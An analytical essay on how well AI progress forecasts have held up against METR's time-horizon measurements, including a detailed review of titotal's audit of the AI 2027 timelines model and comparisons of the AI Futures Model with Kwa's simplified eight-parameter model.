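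Cotra had also made ten predictions about tasks with no trend to extrapolate, and she scored them in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). She had thought it about 80% likely that AI could solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and several systems achieved perfect scores. AI had also finished a Pokémon game, which she had put in the same 80% group. AI was nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests, which she had thought about 20% likely. Overall, she judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. That estimate is loose, since two AI models helped her score the predictions and, as she notes, tasks that are easy to specify also tend to be easier for AI.

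The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel has also been too cautious. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the institute asked the panel to predict the best score AI would reach on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed, about five years ahead of the median forecast.

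GPT-5.2 achieved that score on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. The benchmark's problems change, so AI could score lower on later sets, though the institute says the question will resolve at 33% or more. The set was also small, with 15 problems according to a reader's comment, so 33% means five solved and the experts' 14% means about two. At the time of the survey, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 added only two problems to those that AI had already solved. The experts were still wrong about the best single model, but a difference of three problems is weak evidence about their general accuracy.

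The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts, made in April and May 2026, of METR's 80% time horizon at the end of the year. Starting from 1.5 hours, the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. This was already above the public's median and only 18 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months of the year left.

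The medians look much like an extrapolation of the old trend, though the panel may have reached them by other reasoning. A horizon of 1.5 hours on 20 April that doubles every 207 days reaches 3.5 hours by 31 December. A forecaster who used METR's recent pace, a doubling every four months, would have expected 6.4 hours, nearly twice as much.

The year's final figure will probably be well above all three medians. Naam compares real work at OpenAI with a benchmark-based estimate of nearly nine hours, but that estimate is an extrapolation, so METR's own measurement could differ.

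### Forecasts that expected too much

Events have so far moved more slowly than in AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The project later estimated the real pace at about 65% of the scenario's, then revised that to nearer 75%. At those rates, developments that the scenario places a year away take about 18 and 16 months respectively. The project was grading its own work, but it had little reason to exaggerate how far events lagged behind the scenario.

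This miss does not count against extrapolating METR's trend, because the group had formed its views on timing and written most of the scenario before METR published its chart. Progress in 2025 was slower than the group forecast but faster than METR's long-run trend line.

By early 2026 the group had made the opposite mistake. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says that coding had progressed faster than expected over the previous three to five months. The group's median for the current doubling time had been 5.5 months. Kokotajlo shortened his to 4 months and Lifland his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he thought was needed for full automation of coding from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his new doubling time, the lower target alone brings the date of full automation forward by more than six months. In the next update,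 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group shortened its timelines only slightly.

Greenblatt's forecasts similarly changed direction. At the start of 2025, he saw good arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps including a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached about three hours. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he cut his probability of full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%. His probability for 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%.

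Progress had been faster than the long-run trend. Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. He thought a single jump might explain the difference, and expected a doubling time of about 170 days over the next two years. Doubling at that rate from GPT-5's three hours gives a little over six hours by February 2026, which is half of METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 but within the wide confidence interval.

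Several new models then performed better than he had expected. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 to just under 30%, slightly above his original estimate. One of his mistakes was to underestimate AI on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He had expected AI's time horizon on these to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, and now put it at about 20 times, because an AI can write its own tests and keep correcting its work.

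Simply extending the long-run trend would have avoided these swings, but it would have predicted progress that was too slow throughout. Greenblatt's adjustments tracked the latest models more closely, but he admitted that his new guesses were also unstable.

Later evidence has not settled whether progress is ahead of AI 2027 or behind it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes METR's November study of Anthropic, which found progress at roughly twice the earlier rate, as evidence that events are several months ahead of the scenario. He adds that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Naam concludes that progress is behind, because in OpenAI's internal data the 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly between June and October than the scenario implies.

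The two measure different things. METR's figure concerns scores on tasks that are easy to check, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that such scores may exaggerate the real improvement. METR also thinks that progress from 2023 to 2025, its basis for comparison, may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave a far more extreme intuitive estimate, that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into them and faster individuals do not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

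### From benchmarks to the date of the milestone

So far, forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions has been of little help in deciding whose long-range views to trust. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every job by 2030 did about as well on these questions as people who expected it later. In the persuasion tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between short-range accuracy and beliefs about existential risk. Forecasters who agree on next year's benchmark scores can still disagree by decades about full automation if they disagree about how much the benchmarks leave out.

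Reinforcement learning helps explain the gap METR found in November between checkable tasks and those that need judgement. Newsroom America reports that it has driven gains in coding and maths but is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. METR also found that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Cotra, too, treated the time horizon and research automation as separate questions. After deciding that her horizon forecast was much too low, she kept her probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2026 at about 10%.

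These cases also don't cleanly separate trend extrapolation from expert judgment, because most expert forecasters know the trends. Cotra started from METR's trend line, Steinhardt looked at past scores, and many respondents to the AI Digest survey multiplied last year's revenue by a growth rate. Scoring their forecasts mostly measures whether their adjustments to the trend helped. People forecasting by intuition, without knowing the trend, might have done worse, but none of these studies tested this.

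The persuasion tournament is the only one of these studies that scored experts and a fixed extrapolation rule on the same questions, but its published comparison does not separate AI from the other topics. Researchers could fill this gap with little extra work by recording a simple extrapolation, with its data and doubling time, whenever they ask experts for a forecast. They would need many questions over several years, because a single new model can move several benchmarks at once. The systems released in early 2026 proved forecasts by Cotra, Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project wrong within weeks of each other, so those three misses are closer to one surprise than to three independent tests.

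## An audit of the AI 2027 timelines model

A short-range forecast can be scored within a year or two, but judging a long-range model before its outcome is known requires examining how it works. In June 2025, titotal did this for the AI 2027 timelines model by reading the write-up and code, redrawing the curves and running part of the calculation backwards. The critique covers only the forecast of when AI will automate coding, and Lifland checked it for factual errors before publication.

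### How the model worked

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) uses two methods to predict when the leading AI company will have a superhuman coder. It defines this as an AI that can do any coding task in AI research, cheaply enough for the company to run 30 copies per human research engineer, with each copy working 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

The time-horizon method extends METR's trend at 80% success:

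1. The horizon starts at 15 minutes, METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
2. Each forecaster chooses a target. Jurkovic's median is 1.5 months of work (240 hours), and Lifland's is 10 years (20,000 hours).
3. The first doubling takes about 4.5 months. Lifland gives a 45% chance that later doublings take equally long, 45% that each takes 10% less time than the last, and 10% that each takes 10% more. Jurkovic's figures are 50%, 40% and 10%.
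4. The model adds about four months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better AI than they have released.
5. AI that helps with research shortens the wait.

Lifland preferred the benchmarks-and-gaps method. It starts with RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning research tasks, and estimates when AI will score 1.5, roughly the level of the best human. It then estimates how long AI would take to get from there to a superhuman coder. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied its own estimates. These are the medians, in months of progress at the 2024 pace:

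| Remaining gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person weeks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

Only the first row and the cost-and-speed row have much data behind them. For the third row, Lifland guessed three ranges, had an AI model multiply them, and kept the result of 0.8 to 45 months because it seemed roughly right.

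Both methods use Monte Carlo simulation. Most parameters have a lognormal distribution, in which the true value is as likely to be more than double the median as less than half of it. In the simulation, the gaps also tend to be large or small together, so the results don't depend on errors in them cancelling out.

The results were these median dates:

| Forecaster | Time-horizon method | Benchmarks and gaps | Overall view |
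|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 |
| Lifland | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
| FutureSearch | none | 2032 | 2033 |

Schwarz's *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* attributes FutureSearch's later date to a disagreement about what a company would need to develop superhuman coding. But the time-horizon method gave Lifland and Jurkovic the same median year even though their targets were far apart, largely because of the shape of the curve.

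### A curve that reaches infinity

Suppose the first doubling takes T₀ months and each later one is shorter by a fraction α. The first n doublings together take

t = T₀ + T₀(1 − α) + T₀(1 − α)² + … = T₀ × [1 − (1 − α)ⁿ] / α

As n grows, (1 − α)ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so even infinitely many doublings take only T₀/α. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and a reduction of 10%, that is 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. Solving for n and putting the result into H = H₀ × 2ⁿ gives the horizon after t months:

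H(t) = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

The exponent, log 2 divided by log 0.9, is negative, so the horizon becomes infinite when the bracketed term reaches zero at 45 months, around the end of 2028. When titotal used the formula to calculate the horizon in 2030, the result was a complex number with a negative real part.

The limit of 45 months contains neither the starting horizon nor the target. The following waits, in months, leave out research automation and the adjustments in step 4:

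| Start | Target | Steady doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 | 29 |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 | 37 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 206 | 45 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 234 | 45 |

A Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the real simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date stayed at mid-2026 because of the runs in which each doubling took less time than the last, but the other runs moved the median about eight years, to 2035. The starting horizon therefore affected the full model's forecast but had little effect on the superexponential part.

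Lifland answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon this far should also lower the chance of superexponential growth, because the arguments for it are stronger at long horizons. Mowshowitz similarly said that the 2025 settings were never meant for an AI that can only do nanosecond tasks. This is a reasonable defence of the model's results for 2025, but it means that the forecaster has to work out, separately from the model, what the starting horizon implies about the curve.

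The defence does not cover the target, on which there was a real 80-fold disagreement. Moving from Jurkovic's target to Lifland's adds 29 months if the doubling time stays constant, but only 8 if each doubling is shorter than the last. In the second case, the ratio T₀/α matters most, because it is the upper limit on the total time the doublings can take. Changing α from 10% to 5% doubles this limit to 90 months, and changing it from 10% to 20% halves the limit to 22.5 months.

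The April model nevertheless set α to exactly 10% in every superexponential run, while Lifland's range for the target ran from one month to 1,200 years. titotal thought it "crazy" to leave such an influential parameter without any uncertainty. When Lifland added some in May 2025, the medians of both methods moved by only about a month. This small shift doesn't show that α is unimportant, because varying a parameter on both sides of its old value can widen a forecast while barely moving the median.

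### The case for ten per cent

The write-up offered four arguments for superexponential growth, and titotal disputed all of them.

One argument was that companies now release models sooner after training them. AI 2027 claimed that this strengthened the case, but titotal showed that it weakens it. If older models sat unreleased for longer, the true gaps between generations were longer than release dates suggest, and recent progress has been slower than it looks. Lifland withdrew the argument.

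Another argument for the curve was that METR had measured a doubling time of 3.5 months since 2024, compared with 7 months since 2019. But the shorter figure rested on few data points, and progress could have moved to a faster steady pace or had a temporary boost. Even a lasting acceleration would not be evidence for this particular curve over the many others that bend upwards.

The AI 2027 timelines forecast also argued that long tasks require fewer new skills. Its guess was that getting from one-week to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as from one-hour to one-week tasks. Each step is about six doublings, and 0.9⁶ is 0.53, so a 10% reduction per doubling matches that guess. titotal doubted the guess because AI can learn short tasks from plentiful examples and tutorials, while a one-year project usually needs someone with years of experience.

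The group's last argument was that the horizon must eventually become infinite. This is less obvious than it sounds under METR's definition, because an AI that beats every human could still succeed less often as tasks get longer. The group acknowledged this difficulty in its write-up. titotal objected that an infinite horizon, taken literally, means doing a task that would take a person forever.

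Lifland still expects the horizon to become infinite eventually. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from 2026, he argues that an AI able to do a 100-year task would already plan well and correct its own mistakes, so a 500-year task would require little additional skill. But he also says that the shape of the curve is very hard to set, and that he used 0.9 as the multiplier in the original model because it seemed roughly reasonable. His argument supports some acceleration at some point, but it gives no reason to expect an infinite horizon after 45 months rather than 90.

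### Running research automation backwards

The model had a separate term for AI that speeds up AI research, and applied it to all three types of curve, so even the "exponential" curve grew faster than exponentially. In the median case, AI sped up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.1 in 2025, and by a factor of 5.5 (Jurkovic) or 8.5 (Lifland) by the time the superhuman coder arrived. titotal reports that removing this term made Lifland's median under benchmarks and gaps four years later.

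titotal tested it with a backcast, which runs the equations into the past. The result implied that AI progress in 2025 was already 66% faster than in 2022. In the same write-up, Jurkovic estimated that chatbots and coding assistants had made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster. titotal blamed the equation, which let the multiplier fall below 1 in earlier years, as if AI had once slowed research down.

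Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that they hadn't had the chance to study this criticism in depth, and that the speed-up seemed intuitively reasonable. In December 2025, the team added a note to the write-up about a bug in the same equation. The authors had meant only the part of the multiplier above 1 to grow exponentially, but the code applied the growth to the whole multiplier. Halfway from 1.1 to 8.5, the two versions give:

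intended: 1 + 0.1 × √(7.5/0.1) = 1.87

in the code: 1.1 × √(8.5/1.1) = 3.06

The bug made the median about nine months too early. The intended version would have passed titotal's test, because running it backwards lowers the multiplier towards 1 but never below it. Checking the model against the past had pointed to a real error in a part that had seemed right to its authors.

The term also rested on a mistaken assumption. Lifland explains in the interview that the model assumed software improves twice as fast if AI makes researchers twice as productive, but improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Accounting for this in the May 2025 update moved the median 13 months later under the time-horizon method and 8 months later under benchmarks and gaps. Lifland credited another reader, Peter Johnson, with suggesting or inspiring the changes in that update.

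### Data and graphs outside the simulation

The benchmarks-and-gaps method started from an assumption as well as data. AI 2027 fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to the best RE-Bench scores and found that AI would reach a score of 1.5 some time in 2026. This date depended on an assumed ceiling of about 2, because scores that are still rising give little indication of where they will level off.

*Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, as first published in April, said that changing the ceiling made little difference. titotal pointed out that the authors had tried only ceilings above 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach the required score. The authors later added that their statement held within the range they had tested.

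titotal then let a fitting program choose the ceiling, and the curve levelled off at about 0.5. titotal did not believe this result and offered it as a demonstration that the method fails. Lifland saw no reason to give it any weight, since METR's reference solutions already scored 1. He was right to overrule the fit, because the best AI score had reached 1.13 by the end of 2025.

However, the simulation did not use the logistic curve either, because each forecaster entered a range of dates by judgement. Lifland's 80% range ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. Jurkovic's most likely date was in the second half of 2025, which proved too early. titotal first called the write-up false on this point, but withdrew the word after finding the ranges in one of its tables. titotal still maintained that readers would think the forecast came from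 the fitted curve. Lifland said that the curve had informed the ranges and agreed to make the difference clear.

The best-known graph, which appeared on the AI 2027 website, had a similar problem. It showed METR's data with a curve rising to a superhuman coder in early 2027, but the simulation had not produced that curve. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, shared versions of the graph, and Alexander called it AI 2027's prediction. Its caption gave a 15% reduction per doubling instead of 10%, and the first version left out METR's two earliest models and showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15.

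Lifland said the graph was only meant to give a rough sense of the model. He then plotted actual simulation runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, and agreed that the published curve did not represent them. A new AI model's result near that curve was therefore little evidence about whether the simulation was right.

### Eleven points and six futures

titotal also asked how much METR's data could reveal about the shape of the curve. Two equations with three adjustable numbers each fitted the 11 points almost equally well. One was the superexponential curve with a reduction of 8.4% per doubling, and it reached infinity before 2030. The other sped up more gradually and gave a horizon of a few months in 2030.

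To show how wide the choice was, titotal drew six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, and endorsed none of them:

| Story | Reaches Jurkovic's target | Reaches Lifland's target |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027 superexponential, with research automation | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Recent fast pace continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gradual acceleration | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
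| METR's long-run trend | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

The top two curves rose too fast. In May 2026, the Claude Mythos preview had an 80% horizon of about three hours, far short of Jurkovic's 240 hours. The second curve uses Jurkovic's median inputs, so its error is evidence against that set of inputs but not against every run of the simulation.

Measurements like this one are slow to distinguish between the remaining possibilities. Starting from 15 minutes in April 2025, steady doublings every 4.5 months give about 1 hour 50 minutes by May 2026. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the last, without any research automation, the figure is about 2 hours 20 minutes. METR's result was above both, and the gap between the two projections is small compared with the uncertainty in METR's recent estimates. After 45 months, however, steady doubling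 gives 256 hours and the other curve reaches infinity.

### What the authors conceded and what they defended

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for pointing out mistakes. They conceded that the graph was misleading and that the argument about release dates was faulty. They also accepted that their dates for RE-Bench conflicted with their own time-horizon curves, and that it might be better to drop RE-Bench from the model. They agreed to explain that the "exponential" case also accelerates.

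They defended the model's overall approach. They would have liked more data, but thought no model could yet include all the important factors and have data for every part. Lifland preferred to make a best guess about each factor and adjust fitted results by judgement. He found titotal's more gradual curve less plausible than his own, though he accepted that his choice was fairly arbitrary. He added that, if the rest of the model was right, the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would stay above 10% without the superexponential assumption.

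At first, the two wrote that the criticisms would not change their overall median much. Lifland later wrote that a significant change was plausible. In the model that replaced this one in December 2025, research automation has a much smaller effect before AI fully automates coding.

titotal's answer to the argument about best guesses was that extra complexity often makes a model worse when data are sparse and noisy. But a steady doubling time also assumes a value for α, exactly zero, and METR's long-run trend proved too slow. The two sides disagree about whether an educated guess is likely to be closer to the truth than zero, and 11 data points cannot settle that.

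Mowshowitz praised the substance of the critique and accepted several of its findings, including the need for more uncertainty in the parameters and the problem with the backcast. But he thought titotal was holding a forecast about human society to the standards of physics. He argued that a curve meant to describe a future feedback loop need not fit the years before the loop began, and that nonsense output after a singularity is tolerable. He thought the criticisms affected how soon to expect a superhuman coder but did not change the basic picture. He would have kept something like the simpler time-horizon method, with more uncertainty, and used the list of gaps only to inform his judgement.

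The bug weakens his defence of the poor fit to the past, because the error in the equation made the backcast wrong and also distorted the forecast.

### Whether the parameters were fitted to intuition

A harsher commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many AI forecasters write, suspected that the authors had tuned the model's many free parameters until its output agreed with what they already believed. If so, the output only restated their intuition and could not count as separate evidence for it.

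Lifland replied that he had tried not to do this but probably had to some extent, and he agreed that the number of free parameters was a reason to distrust the model. He said that the modelling had also influenced his views. In the interview, he recalls that work on the simple forecast helped bring his median for broadly superhuman AI forward from the mid-2030s to about 2031. Kokotajlo said that the modelling, along with new evidence, had moved his median from 2027 to 2028. By then the scenario was largely written, and the team kept its dates because 2027 still seemed plausible. Lifland describes the timelines forecast mainly as an explanation of the team's reasoning.

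In the benchmarks and gaps model, Jurkovic had the earliest median, Lifland the next and FutureSearch the latest, which is also the order of their overall views. The forecasters could have produced this pattern by tuning the model to their beliefs or by honestly disagreeing about the inputs. Either way, anyone deciding whom to believe would have to judge the inputs, because the forecasters used the same equations and still reached different medians.

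The audit also shows that adding a factor can reduce the influence of what forecasters know. METR had measured the starting horizon, and the forecasters had thought hard about the target, but once they added a guessed value for α, neither made much difference to the date in the superexponential runs. Research automation does affect AI progress, and METR's later work inside Anthropic supports including it. But this model's equation for it, which moved a median by four years, contained a bug and a false assumption about returns.

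A modeller can catch some of these problems before publishing by varying each input widely and running the equations backwards. The 15-nanosecond test required changing only one number in the code.

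## The same forecast with many factors and with few

A modeller can find out how much a factor matters by adding it to a model or removing it and seeing how far the forecast date moves. Between December 2025 and August 2026, forecasters did this several times with closely related models of how AI will automate AI research. The AI Futures Project replaced its AI 2027 timelines model with one that has 33 parameters by Kwa's count. Kwa then reduced that model to 8 parameters, and the project later built a version with 3.

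### What the larger model contains

The AI Futures Model is a loop with five steps:

1. Training computation multiplied by software efficiency gives effective compute, which stands for how capable the company's best AI is.
2. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks.
3. Coding labour, from people and AI together, combines with the computing power set aside for experiments. The two determine how much experimental work the company can do.
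4. The model multiplies this by research taste, the skill of choosing good research directions and experiments and learning from the results. The product is research effort.
5. Research effort raises software efficiency, with each improvement harder to find than the last, and the loop starts again.

The results fall into three stages. The first ends with an automated coder. The AI Futures Project defines this milestone as the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The second ends when AI also matches the best human researcher in research taste, so that the company no longer needs people for AI research. In the third, AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of what is possible.

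The date of the first stage still depended on METR's chart. Each forecaster extended the trend in the 80% time horizon and judged what horizon an automated coder would need. The model converted that judgement into the amount of effective compute required.

To explain why the new dates were later, the group ran the old and new models with Lifland's median inputs and compared when each produced a superhuman coder. The old time-horizon method gave January 2027 and the new model gave December 2031. The group divided the five years roughly as follows:

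| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates of inputs, mostly about the time horizon | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before it fully automates coding | 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Computing power needed for experiments | 1 year |

With steady doublings, the old method gave September 2028, which narrows the gap to a little over three years. The group therefore describes the shift as three to five years.

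Only 0.6 years of the five-year shift came from new measurements, which showed that the 80% horizon had grown more slowly than the old inputs implied. Most of the rest came from changes to the equations and to the group's projections. The two-year item corrected a factor that the old model already contained. That model had ignored diminishing returns to research and overestimated how much AI would help along the way, partly because of the bug in its code. The clearest missing factor was the computing power needed for experiments, and adding it moved the date by about a year.

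### Kwa's eight parameters

Kwa spent about 15 hours on his model, which he published through METR in February 2026. It has two equations:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × [log(C × S) − log E])

S′ is the rate at which software efficiency rises. The function σ is an S-shaped curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. The other symbols are:

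| Symbol | Meaning | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| S | Software efficiency | Growing 5-fold a year in January 2026 |
| C | Computing power | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly |
| L | Human labour | Doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| f | Share of AI research tasks that AI can do | 25% to 50% in January 2026 |
| α | How much extra labour adds to research | About 0.1 to 0.35 |
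| ζ | How much extra computing power adds | About 0.5 to 0.9 |
| β | How fast software improvements get harder to find | 0.3 to 1 |
| v | How fast automation rises with effective compute | 1/v is between 1.5 and 4.2 |
| E | Effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks | Follows from f in January 2026 |

People work only on the tasks that AI cannot do. If AI does a share f of the tasks, the same staff can concentrate on the remaining 1 − f, so each of those tasks gets 1/(1 − f) times as much labour. The exponent α then reduces the effect, because doubling the labour does not double the research. With α at 0.2, near the middle of Kwa's range, the effects are:

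| Share automated | Labour per remaining task | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.15 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1.6 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 2.5 times |

A reader can estimate the date without running the simulation. The second equation implies that the odds of automation, f/(1 − f), equal (C × S/E)^v. If f starts at 37.5%, the odds are 0.6, and at 99% they are 99, so they must rise 165-fold. With 1/v at 2.85, the middle of its range, effective compute must grow by 165^2.85, or about two million times. Effective compute grows 13-fold a year, because software grows 5-fold and computing power 2.6-fold. Growing two-million-fold at that rate takes about 5.7 years from January 2026, which puts the date in the autumn of 2031.

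Kwa's simulation gives a median of 2032 for 99% automation of AI research. (He gives late 2032 in his introduction and mid-2032 in his results.) The simulation gives a later date than the shortcut partly because growth in computing power slows after 2029.

### What Kwa removed

Kwa dropped five things that the larger model includes:

- He left out the time horizon and any superexponential growth in it, and entered the growth of software efficiency directly.
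- In the larger model, the curve for coding automation levels off at 105% by default, so AI eventually does every coding task. Kwa called that number somewhat arbitrary. His own curve approaches 100% but never gets there.
- The larger model lets extra work on one task make up slightly for a shortage on another, and Kwa's does not.
- Research taste would have needed about six more parameters. Kwa thinks that in its early form it resembles the planning involved in coding, and he ignores the later form.
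- The larger model limits how far computing power can make up for a shortage of labour. Kwa used a simpler formula without that limit, since the ratio between the two changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period.

He describes the first three choices as deliberately conservative, and leaving out superhuman research taste also makes the date later. Only the last choice makes it earlier. Readers therefore know more about the likely error than if each omission could move the date either way. For instance, someone who expects AI to develop excellent research taste can treat 2032 as probably too late for that reason. But 2032 is not a firm upper limit, because the parameter ranges are still educated guesses.

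Kwa also varied each parameter in turn while drawing the others at random. Two parameters delayed the median date most. It moved to 2034 when software improvements got harder to find at a rate near the top of his range (β = 0.9), and to 2036 when automation responded slowly to effective compute (1/v above 3.6). When 1/v is 3.6, going from 50% to 73% automation takes 37 times as much effective compute. The relative importance of labour and computing power made little difference, because both were growing quickly.

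Kwa concluded from these results and his experiments with the larger model that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. In the online discussion of the METR note, one of the larger model's builders said Kwa's model was implausibly confident about 99% automation before 2040. Kwa agreed that his overall view was less certain than his model's output.

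Another reader extended the model to let unautomated tasks hold back the rest more strongly, a factor that economists generally consider crucial. This moved the forecast date by perhaps two years. The same reader found that the shape of the automation curve and the growth rate of computing power mattered much more. Kwa agreed about the curve. His own sensitivity analysis could not have shown the effect of its shape, because it varied only the steepness of the same S-shaped curve.

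### One number that moves the date by two decades

Kwa abandoned the time horizon mainly because of a parameter that sets how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last. Changing this parameter can move the larger model's date from 2028 to 2049, and the later date corresponds to steady doublings.

The size of this effect depends on the forecaster's other inputs, so it can be much smaller for another forecaster using the same equations. When Kokotajlo switched to steady doublings in December 2025 and kept the rest of his own inputs, the date moved by only five years, to 2034. When he also used a doubling time of about four months, the date was 2030. The forecasters' targets help explain why Kokotajlo's date moved less than Lifland's. Kokotajlo then thought that an automated coder needed an 80% horizon of 3 years, while Lifland's median was 125 years, which is more than five doublings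 further away. With more doublings to go, a small change in each one adds up to a larger change in the date.

Kwa wanted to replace time horizon with uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies the work a company's staff can do. A reader objected that he had presented removing uncertainty as an improvement in itself. The reader argued that if nobody knows whether doublings will get easier, a good model should reflect that uncertainty, and that precise models tend to make people overconfident. Kwa replied that the uncertainty came from the poorly understood link between time horizon and uplift, and that forecasters could avoid relying on this link by measuring uplift directly. He also thought modellers should not artificially widen a model's range to match their overall doubts.

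The objection holds as long as the measurements are missing. Kwa acknowledged that his uplift figure, about 1.4 to 2.5, was an educated guess, but he tried to show that even rough figures could rule out the later dates. Uplift of 1.6 at the start of 2026 would mean that AI could do 37.5% of the work, since 1 − 1/1.6 = 0.375, and he assumed that the share a year earlier was at most 20%. A rise that steep would bring full automation of coding before about 2045.

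But Kwa had taken the 1.6 from the AI Futures Project's website, and a member of the project told him it should have been 1.8. The corrected figure makes the curve about a third steeper. This strengthens his argument, but it also shows how much his result depended on one guess from the model he was trying to improve on.

### How much the measurements themselves can move

Both the larger model and plain extrapolation start from METR's estimates, which themselves depend on modelling choices. In January 2026, one of the method's main developers wrote in METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) that many people overstate its precision. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tests several of these choices. It followed the correction of a curve-fitting mistake that had made recent 50% horizons up to 20% too long.

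METR fits a curve to each AI's results, and better results can lower the AI's 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes fails very short tasks, and the fitting procedure makes its whole curve shallower to account for those failures. When METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

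The effects of other choices on the 50% horizon were:

| Choice | Effect |
|---|---|
| Other reasonable curves | Up to 35% shorter for recent models |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 40% shorter for Claude Opus 4.6, usually within 10% for others |
| Treating every task over 8 hours as an 8-hour task | 10% to 15% shorter for recent models |
| Correcting for errors in the estimated length of tasks | Perhaps 30% shorter for the leading models, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |

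The last correction matters because the estimates of how long tasks take humans are rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. The estimates for the longest tasks are probably too high, which inflates the horizons of the best models.

Even the 40% reduction lowers the starting point by only about three-quarters of a doubling, or three months if each doubling takes four. It affects the trend more. Going from GPT-5's 3 hours to 12 hours in six months implies a doubling time of three months, while reaching only 7 hours 11 minutes, the private-task estimate, implies nearly five. Over ten further doublings, that difference adds about a year and a half. Most of the alternatives stay within METR's confidence intervals, and METR still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty.

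METR also compared models with more and fewer parameters. Its standard method estimates a separate steepness for each AI's curve, while one of the alternatives gives all the AIs the same steepness. METR left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted the curves to the rest and predicted the results on the missing family. The single shared steepness predicted best. The AIs probably do differ somewhat in steepness, but estimating each one separately added more error than it removed, which is an example of the trade-off between bias and variance. The test only covered predictions about similar tasks, though, so it doesn't show which model best forecasts a distant milestone.

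### New judgements and new methods in 2026

Three months after the larger model moved the group's forecast dates later, the group moved them earlier. In the April update, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from 2032 to mid-2030. The group had added data on three new AI models, and the reasons for the shift included its use of shorter doubling times and Kokotajlo's lower target for the time horizon.

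Simple extrapolation shows roughly how much each of Kokotajlo's two changes mattered. The lower target brings the forecast forward by only about six months. Going from a horizon of one hour to one working year (2,000 hours) takes 11 doublings, so shortening each from 5.5 months to 4 brings the forecast forward by more than 16 months. Most of the change therefore came from his estimate of a faster trend, which new data supported, rather than from his judgement about the target.

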